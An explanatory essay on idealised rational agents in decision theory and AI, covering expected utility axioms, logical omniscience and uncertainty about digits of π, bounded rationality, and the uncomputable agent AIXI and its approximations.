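# Idealised rational agents in AI and the assumption of correct reasoning

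## What does it mean to define an agent by a decision theory?

An idealised rational agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that has beliefs and values and always takes the action they favour. Economists use such agents to model buyers and investors, and philosophers use them to work out what rationality requires. AI researchers have used them to describe the machines they hope, or fear, they will build. Much theoretical work on AI safety concerns machines of this kind rather than existing programs. Critics of that work regularly object that it takes the hardest part for granted by assuming that the agent has correctly worked out what follows from its beliefs and what its actions will cause.

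In this literature, a decision theory is a rule that identifies the rational action, given an agent's beliefs and values. Defining an agent by a decision theory means specifying only its credences (the probabilities it assigns to statements), its utility function (a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for the agent) and the rule. The definition includes no algorithm or time limit. An ideal agent always picks the action its decision theory recommends, and its reasoning has no limits.

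### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as rain. An outcome is something the agent cares about, such as a comfortable walk. An act assigns one outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Leaving the umbrella at home means a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, while carrying it means a fairly comfortable stroll either way.

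Suppose the very comfortable stroll has utility 10, the fairly comfortable one 7 and the miserable one 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state), summed over all the states.

If an agent's credence in rain is 0.2, going without the umbrella scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking it scores 7. If the credence is 0.4, going without scores 6, so taking the umbrella scores higher. Expected utility theory, the orthodox decision theory, is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest score.

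### What the axioms prove

Why should anyone take an average, and where would numbers like 10 and 7 come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions in 1944 by starting from preferences alone. Their agent compares lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
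- *Transitivity*: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that the agent refuses every chance of it, however small.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

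Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. This number summarises the traveller's preferences, but the traveller need never have thought of it, which is why theorists write that such an agent behaves "as if" it maximised expected utility.

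Many philosophers doubt the completeness axiom, since a rational person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. The independence axiom conflicts with the choices many people make in a famous puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery of a hundred tickets, tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 whatever you choose. For the other 34 tickets, you can have either $2,400 for certain or $2,500 on 33 of them and nothing on the last. Most people take the certain money. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the $2,500 gamble, although the only change is to a prize common to both options. No utility function over the sums of money fits that pair of choices.

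The theorem's more important feature for the question of correct reasoning is that the lottery supplies the probabilities, as a roulette wheel does. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit isn't given the probabilities. She may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge how far they apply to that day. Savage extended the theory to cases like hers by deriving the credences as well. His agent has preferences over acts, and these reveal its beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads is more likely. Savage proved that if preferences over acts satisfy his own, longer list of axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function, and the agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from both. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926.

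Savage needed some strong assumptions for this. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that results in a wet walk in bright sunshine. Savage also thought the theory valid only in what he called small worlds. Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, explains this restriction with a proverb Savage used. A small world is one in which you can always look before you leap.

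Both theorems guarantee only that an agent's preferences or credences are coherent, meaning free from contradiction, and not that the credences are accurate. An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be badly wrong about the world, because the axioms yield whatever probabilities the agent's preferences imply.

### A one-dollar contract

A small example shows how much this leaves open. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts for programming jobs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it completed the job and lost $1 if it failed. If p is the probability of success, the expected gain from accepting is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1, or 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.5. An agent that values every dollar equally should therefore accept when p exceeds 0.5 and otherwise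 decline.

Suppose an agent believes its chance of succeeding at a task is 0.7 when the true chance is 0.3. It accepts a contract that costs $1 and pays $2 on success, because it expects to gain 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 dollars. On average it loses 40 cents. Over a hundred such contracts it expects to gain $40 but loses about $40, even though it applies its decision rule perfectly every time. Its preferences may still satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness and transitivity.

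The example separates the decision rule, here a single comparison with 0.5, from the reasoning that turned a job description into the number 0.7. The phrase "rational agent" tends to conflate the two. The agent could have arrived at 0.7 without any bad reasoning, perhaps because it had attempted ten similar jobs and been lucky with seven of them. But it might instead have failed at seven and discounted the failures, or overlooked a contradiction between two requirements in the description. The critics have these mistakes of reasoning in mind more than bad luck with evidence.

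Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also separates an agent's goal from its world-model, using the example of a pizza delivery drone. The drone's goal is harmless, but its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. In Levine's formal version, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated over the futures that its own world-model predicts, which may differ from what would really happen.

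Experience may not correct an agent's mistaken model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes an agent that can represent only a limited set of world-models, settles on those that best fit its data, and then takes the best action according to them. But the data come from the agent's own actions. Suppose we reverse the numbers in the contracts example, so that the agent puts its chance of success at 0.3 when the truth is 0.7. It declines every job, and so never sees the successes that would correct its estimate.

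The objection is that when theorists describe an AI by its credences, utility function and decision rule, they state a rule that fits on one line and assume the agent can correctly do the reasoning needed to follow it, which is nearly all the work.

Defenders have a reply that is partly right. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the expected utility rule determines which act an agent should choose, but not the process that leads to the choice. An agent does not have to list its options and calculate their expected utilities. If calculating takes time or effort, simply turning left or right will usually have higher expected utility than working out which way to turn. Habits, plans and reflexes, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, can be good ways of maximising expected utility.

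This answers a crude version of the charge, that ideal agents would have to spend their lives doing arithmetic. It is a weaker reply to the version above, because whatever process the agent uses still has to arrive at the right act, and the theory doesn't explain how. In an example from Schwarz, someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. You win by saying "181 and 457", and arithmetic you already accept implies that this is the answer. Most people couldn't work it out in time, but an agent that fits the model says it at once, because the model assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it believes.

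According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of the economist Paul Samuelson moved economic modelling away from how people reason and towards what they choose. Economists left the reasoning out deliberately. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" for rational choice under limits of information and computation, thought this omission was what was wrong with the theory.

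### Standard, prediction, blueprint

How much the omission matters depends on what the ideal agent is for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separately criticises expected utility theory as a normative standard, as a way of analysing advanced AI and as a design target. We can assess the contract for each of these uses.

The theory works well as a standard for judging choices. We can say that the agent that lost 40 cents made a choice that fitted its estimate, but that its estimate was poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. A standard can be useful without describing any actual agent. Peano's axioms, for example, define correct arithmetic but don't explain how children add or how to teach them.

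Prediction is harder, because the forecaster needs the agent's own estimate, mistakes included, and the ideal model cannot supply it. A forecaster who knows that the agent wants money, and that its true chance is 0.3, will predict that it declines, but it accepts because it puts the chance at 0.7. Predictions about advanced AI often rely on very little information. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance of an agent's goals by a utility function drawn at random, and asks whether most such functions would give the agent reason to seek power. The agent in this model faces a decision tree whose chance branches have predetermined probabilities, and it follows whichever strategy has the highest expected utility by those probabilities. It therefore cannot mistake a 0.3 chance for 0.7, unless we read the probabilities as the agent's own credences,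 in which case the forecaster has to find them out first.

Tarsney grants that treating the agent as an expected utility maximiser is a substantive assumption, though a standard one in the AI safety literature. He is sceptical of a common defence of it, which is that training or competition would weed out agents whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory because they are open to money pumps, series of trades that leave them with a sure loss.

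The third use is as a blueprint, where the omission matters most. A programmer can quickly write "accept if p is above 0.5", but then has to build whatever produces p. Even storing the beliefs is a problem. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without simplifying assumptions the robot needs a credence and a utility for each one. Levine considers the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the whole picture.

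AI researchers took the rational agent as their object of study, knowing that it came from economics. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who describe the field's aim as constructing "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the intelligent agent its unifying theme and defines the field as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act on it. In the textbook's sense, a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. This definition was attractive partly because it is general, including correct inference as one way of acting well among others. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2020) dropped the earlier assumption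 that the agent's objective is fixed and that the agent knows it. As for the agent's reasoning, they concede that perfect rationality is not feasible in complex environments because it requires too much computation, but they keep it as a starting point for analysis.

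## Where does decision theory take correct reasoning for granted?

Perfect rationality takes so much computation partly because of what the theory demands of an agent's beliefs, before the agent has any choice to make. Expected utility theory requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. For credences in statements, these are:

- No statement has a credence below 0.
- Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
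- If two statements can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

The rule about logical truths is already demanding, because many of them are hard to recognise. A formula built from 50 simple propositions might be true however truth values are assigned to them, and the agent has to be certain of it without checking every combination.

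The axioms also constrain how credences follow an inference. Suppose that A entails B, meaning that B must be true if A is. Then B can be true in two ways, either along with A or without it. These exclude each other, so their credences add up:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term can't be negative, so B must be at least as probable as A. If the agent is certain of A, it must also be certain of B. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. So logical omniscience follows from the probability axioms, even if a theorist who adopts them doesn't intend it.

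Savage's framework also assumes correct reasoning, because it requires states to be logically consistent. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise it contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent state, so "take the box" is the same act as "receive $200 for certain". The theory therefore cannot represent a person who hesitates because they don't know the digit.

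### Betting on a digit of π

Savage himself observed, in a 1967 passage quoted by Lipman, that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with decision theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

Suppose an agent hasn't computed a particular digit of π. As far as anyone has found, the digits of π behave statistically like random ones, so a credence of 1/10 in each of the ten possible values seems sensible. Researchers use the term logical uncertainty for this kind of uncertainty, about facts that computation alone could settle. But suppose the digit is in fact 7. This follows from the definition of π and from arithmetic that the agent accepts, so the probability axioms require a credence of 1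 that the digit is 7 and 0 that it is anything else, which makes the credences of 1/10 incoherent.

A bookmaker who has computed the digit can profit from this. The agent will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 3, since its credences make that a fair price. It will pay the same for a ticket on each of the other wrong digits. The bookmaker sells it all nine for 90 cents and never pays out. The agent will also sell a ticket on 7, the correct digit, for 10 cents, and lose another 90 cents when it pays the dollar.

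A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Normally the bookmaker needs to know only the agent's credences. If an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, anyone can sell it a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.20 and pay back $1 whatever the weather. To exploit an agent that is unsure of a digit of π, the bookmaker must also know the digit. That is more like selling tickets on a finished horse race to someone who hasn't heard the result, and it would be odd to call that buyer irrational. The axioms treat the rain and π cases alike, because in both the loss follows logically from what the agent already accepts.

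*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example of a choice that depends on a computation that will probably never be feasible. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit, then taking the first option if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. This gives no guidance to an agent that can't compute the digit. Yet if the agent can't predict such digits better than a coin toss, it seems clear that it should take the 0.6.

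### Knowing the rules of chess

People rarely bet on π, but they often have all the information they need to solve a problem and still can't work out the answer. In chess, the rules determine which moves are best in every position, and these moves can be identified by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. The rules don't allow a game to go on for ever, so this procedure would eventually label every position. A best move is one that secures the best result available.

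Chess involves no chance or hidden information. Both players see the whole board, and a winning move wins against every reply, so a player doesn't need to guess what the opponent will do. But there are more than 10^40 possible positions, too many for anyone to work through. In chess, "choose the move with the highest expected utility" amounts to "choose the best move", which is correct but doesn't help a player find that move.

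A beginner who has just learned a game knows the same rules as a world champion, and both want to win. According to decision theory, they should have identical credences about which moves win, and should play equally well. They differ only in their reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues include planning in two-player games among the problems where an agent could have a perfect model of the world and still be unable to find the best choice.

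Chess programs that rely on estimates beat every human player, even though those estimates are incoherent if read as credences that a position is won with best play. A program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, often with something like a 60 per cent chance of winning. With best play, each position is already won, drawn or lost, so a 60 per cent credence that it is won is as incoherent as a credence of 1/10 for a digit of π.

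### Deciding how long to think

A chess player also has limited time. Another minute on this move might reveal a trap, but it leaves a minute less for the rest of the game. The player could treat thinking as one more act and choose how much of it to do by expected utility, but would then have to work out how useful the thinking will be.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example in which an agent can take either $100 or an unknown sum, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent's credence that the number is prime is 1/2, each option has an expected value of $100. If it could find out first, it would take the $100 when the number is prime and the $200 when it isn't, for an average of $150, so finding out is worth up to $50. But to decide whether to do the calculation, the agent also has to know what it will cost,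 and it may not know whether its calculator can handle the number. It could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but it may be just as unsure whether either would be worthwhile.

Economists face this regress whenever they model an agent as making the best use of its limited abilities. They assume that an agent unable to work out the best action can still work out the best way of choosing one, even though that may well be harder.

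Lipman's answer is to include every level of choice in the model. The modeller starts with the available actions and adds the agent's uncertainty about them, then every procedure that might reduce that uncertainty, then the uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

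Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't generally reach a point where the construction stops growing. A procedure that includes a computation from every finite level belongs to none of those levels, so it appears only after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that it eventually stops growing, provided that no single computation can draw on too many parts of the agent's uncertainty at once. There is then no further level to consider, and the agent takes whichever option looks best to it.

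Lipman's result makes it consistent to model a limited agent as an optimiser, and only the modeller has to work through the tower of decisions about how to decide. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes as given how good each option looks to the agent. Lipman allows that these perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate", and they may depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. An agent choosing from a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may well miss this if the better strategy is in row 20,000. The model fits an agent that is hopeless at judging which calculations are worth doing as well as it fits one that judges perfectly. Lipman avoids assuming correct reasoning only by leaving open where the agent's judgements come from.

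In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that such towers look less and less like the problems that limited agents face, because each further level takes more thought and brings less benefit. Thorstad would assess each level separately. Suppose a traveller books the first hotel room that meets her requirements, and so misses a much better one. On this view, she may have deliberated rationally, because a longer search would have taken more effort than the likely gain justified, but still acted irrationally by booking the wrong room. She also doesn't face an endless series of problems, because people can probably act on only the first few levels.

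This removes the paradox, but the reasoning problem remains. Thorstad still counts an option at each level as rational only if it has the highest expected utility, so the traveller needs a way to find a good search method. Thorstad points to a view that people do this largely through feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer is wrong. A limited agent could at least do that, but how well it works depends on how reliable the feelings are, which is a question for psychology.

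### Letting agents believe the impossible

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage's question about π in the same volume of the same journal. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), he argued that the problem was entirely general and proposed a weaker notion of possibility, in which something is possible for a person if they don't know it to be false. The digit 3 then remains possible until the person learns otherwise, even though it is mathematically impossible. They can give each digit a credence of 1/10 without breaking any rule, and computing the digit is a way of learning, much like looking out of the window to see whether it is raining.

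The difficulty is deciding which impossible states to include. Lipman's 1999 paper sets out several problems with simply adding inconsistent states to Savage's theory. If an agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and might be wrong about each, the model needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. Savage's axioms then require this supposedly limited agent to rank every act defined over all of them. If an agent understands multiplication but fails to notice that 200 × 1 is 200, the model needs a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. Savage's theory also requires the agent to have sensible preferences given any information, but it is unclear what those would be if the agent learned that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

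Lipman proposes to infer the impossible states from the agent's choices, much as Savage inferred credences. If someone prefers the $100 to the box, the model must include a state in which the box is empty. This avoids the three problems, because the agent never has to rank acts defined over impossible states. But the method applies equally to bad and good reasoners, so it doesn't show how to reason better.

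Philosophers of science also encountered logical omniscience through the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But astronomers had known about the drift for decades. If E is already certain, P(H given E) equals P(H), so on this account the drift could not support any hypothesis, including general relativity.

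In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber replied that physicists did learn something new when they found that the theory entails the drift. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it understood the theory. Garber therefore treated "H entails E" as a separate statement, which can have a credence between 0 and 1. Suppose a physicist's credence in the theory is 0.2. Her credence that the theory entails the drift is 0.6 given that the theory is true, and 0.3 given that it is false. When she sees the derivation, her credence in the theory rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third.

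This result depends on the gap between 0.6 and 0.3, which the axioms don't explain. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence, and that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists. Later philosophers extended Garber's idea to hypotheses that explain the evidence without strictly entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or under-motivated. Garber also relaxes the assumption of correct reasoning only in part. His agent may doubt whether a theory entails an observation, but it must still recognise every truth of elementary propositional logic, including the formula with 50 propositions.

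### An ideal nobody has to reach

Many decision theorists think these repairs are unnecessary, because they use the theory only as a standard for judging choices. In an October 2025 post on a statistics blog, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica defends the ideal agent as a benchmark. Its expected utility is an upper bound on anyone's performance. Analysts usually don't know exactly how limited a decision-maker is, but they can work out what an ideal one would achieve and measure how far the actual one falls short.

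This reply defends the analyst well. The ideal also has some uses for an agent that can't reach it. In the prime-number example, the limited agent can tell from the $150 an informed agent would average that it should never spend more than $50 on finding out. It can also use coherence to catch errors. If it notices that A entails B, and its credence in A is higher than its credence in B, it has to change at least one of the two. But the axioms don't determine which one, or help it find contradictions it hasn't noticed.

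Trying to imitate the ideal agent can be a mistake. Suppose we change the bet on the remote binary digit of π so that the agent can bet on 0, bet on 1, or take 60 cents. A winning bet pays $1. An ideal agent knows the digit, so it always makes the winning bet. An agent that can't compute the digit expects 50 cents from either bet and should take the 60 cents, the only option it knows the ideal agent would turn down.

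Even if a limited agent only aims to get its credences as close to the ideal as it can, the case against guessing relies on a kind of credence that the axioms forbid. A common way to measure closeness is to add up the squared differences between the agent's credences and the truth, so that lower scores are better. An agent with a credence of 1/10 in each of the ten possible digits scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. An agent that picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so a lucky guesser ends up closer to the ideal than the careful agent. Guessing is still a bad policy, because its expected score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but calculating that score requires the forbidden credence of 1/10 that the guess is correct.

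Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that an agent's closeness to the ideal may be undefined until we specify something about its environment, such as whether success in far-fetched circumstances counts as much as success in likely ones. It can also be unclear which parts of the agent to compare with the ideal. Some diners who slightly prefer eggplant to Xi'an noodles will switch to the noodles when the menu also includes a similar but less tasty noodle dish. In one psychological model, such a diner has fixed preferences that she can consult only through noisy samples, so the extra dish gives her useful evidence about how much she likes the noodles. Aronowitz describes a mathematically identical model in which the diner's preferences are just her dispositions to produce those samples. Both models predict the same orders, so watching her choose can't show whether she has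 stable preferences that she sees poorly or no stable preferences at all.

An agent with a hard problem and ten hours of computing time needs to decide how to use that time. Oesterheld and colleagues maintain that no theory could give the best answer for every problem. Their own theory, like the related work on logical induction, aims only for an agent to learn to do well over a long series of problems.

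## How does AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, depend on unlimited reasoning?

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter ignored limits on computation in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and defined an agent meant to do as well as possible in an environment it knows nothing about. This agent, AIXI, plans with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. A single equation defines the whole agent, so the places where it relies on correct reasoning are fairly easy to find.

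### The parts of the equation

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, in each of which it takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. But the player doesn't know whether they are fair, and so has to learn about them while betting.

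AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. Before AIXI has seen anything, it gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing that particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weighting is called Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences.

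The prior is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58.

AIXI learns by discarding programs that contradict what it has observed, and it chooses actions by planning ahead. Let a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, let k be the current cycle, and let m be the last cycle the agent cares about. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an equation equivalent to this one:

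aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible course of events up to cycle m, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce it and multiplies the sum by the total reward the agent would still receive. It adds these products over everything it might observe and, wherever it has a choice, assumes it will take the action with the highest total. It then performs the first action of the best plan. The equation includes learning because the programs have to reproduce the agent's actual past as well as the imagined future.

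### Two programs and two buttons

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1, and the agent's credences are 8/9 and 1/9. If both programs correctly predict the next thousand observations, the odds are still 8 to 1. The odds change only when an observation rules out one of the programs.

The agent now has two buttons. Both programs predict that the green button gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The 10-bit program predicts that the red button gives no reward, and the 13-bit program predicts that it gives a reward of 1 each time. With one cycle left, the agent should press green, because red has an expected reward of only 1/9. With more cycles left, a single press of red would reveal which program is right, and the agent could use that knowledge afterwards.

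If n cycles remain, pressing green throughout earns 0.5n. Trying red first has a 1/9 chance of earning n and an 8/9 chance of earning 0.5(n − 1), for an average of (5n − 4)/9, which is better when n is greater than 8. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, since it explores whenever the information is worth enough under its equation.

The full agent does this with infinitely many programs. To find out which ones fit its past observations, it would have to run them, but some programs run forever without producing the next observation. No general procedure can identify all of these, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The equation that defines AIXI includes only the programs that fit, as if someone had already run them all.

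Hutter points out that if the observations are the digits of π, Solomonoff's method will predict the next digit with high probability after seeing the first few. The method's mixture of programs contains a short one that calculates π, and the theory treats that program's output as known, so AIXI never has to bet on a digit of π that it hasn't computed.

### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

The strongest guarantees concern prediction. Solomonoff proved that the predictions of his mixture converge to the true probabilities for any sequence whose source has probabilities a program can compute. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, plus a constant. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant, even over an infinite number of predictions.

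No agent can have a similar guarantee once its actions affect what happens next. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and action 0 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 in every cycle. In the other, the actions are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of avoiding hell, because either action leads there in one of the two.

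*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. In any particular environment, another agent may do better. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note if the player answers yes. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will keep answering yes. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, so a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

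Legg and Hutter turned this kind of average into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them scores higher.

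AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because the measure uses the same weights that AIXI uses to plan. The score is informative only if those weights are the right ones for judging intelligence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for choosing them.

### The price of ignoring computation

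Hutter considers it a key insight that the theory separates how much data an agent needs from how much computing it does. His example is RSA encryption, where anyone who can find the two prime factors of a large public number can read the messages. The instruction "factor the number, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, and in this sense decryption is easy for AIXI. The theory ignores the extremely long time needed to carry out the instruction. AIXI would win the £100 for factoring 82,717 in ten seconds, and could factor a thousand-digit number just as easily.

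An uncomputable ideal could still be useful if programs could get closer and closer to it. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that a useful ideal must be at least limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the correct one. AIXI is not limit computable, partly because two actions may have exactly equal value, and no finite amount of computing can be relied on to establish a tie.

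An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter prove that such an agent is limit computable, given a suitable definition of value. But nobody running the program would know whether it had run long enough for its current answer to be nearly right.

Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl, a version with limits on the time t and length l of the programs it considers. Here each program recommends an action and also claims how much reward it will earn. AIXItl works in four steps:

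1. Generate every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keep the programs that have been proved never to overstate their expected reward.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits on length (l) and time per cycle (t) that can justify its claims in this way. Here, doing well means being able to justify a high claim. But AIXItl's own time per cycle grows in proportion to 2^l × t. At l = 100 bits, about enough for a dozen characters of text, there are about 10^30 possible programs. Checking the proofs beforehand usually takes even longer.

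AIXItl can also miss a program that acts well but can't prove it. In step 1, it would discard a chess program that has excellent judgement but no proof that its evaluations are modest. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. Unlike AIXI, AIXItl specifies how the reasoning is done, but its method is an exhaustive search that no computer could complete for programs of useful size.

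### A fear that experience never corrects

Unlimited computation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose the button example includes a third program, which agrees with the other two about green but predicts that pressing red will reduce every reward to 0 for ever. If the agent's credence in this program is 10 per cent or more, pressing red isn't worthwhile, however many cycles remain. As long as the agent presses green, all three programs predict the same observations, so its credences never change. If the 13-bit program is true, the agent will earn 0.5 per cycle for ever when it could have earned 1.

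Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen to AIXI. The length of a program depends on its language or, more formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An unlucky choice can give a very short program, and so a very large weight, to an environment that punishes every departure from a fixed behaviour. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic. AIXI then keeps to the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. If the behaviour is a method that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is fewer than an agent that guesses at random.

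The agent here updates its credences correctly and plans perfectly but still does badly, much like the agent in *Epistemic Traps* whose own actions determined what it could learn. For pure prediction, switching to another machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because its prior influences which evidence it collects.

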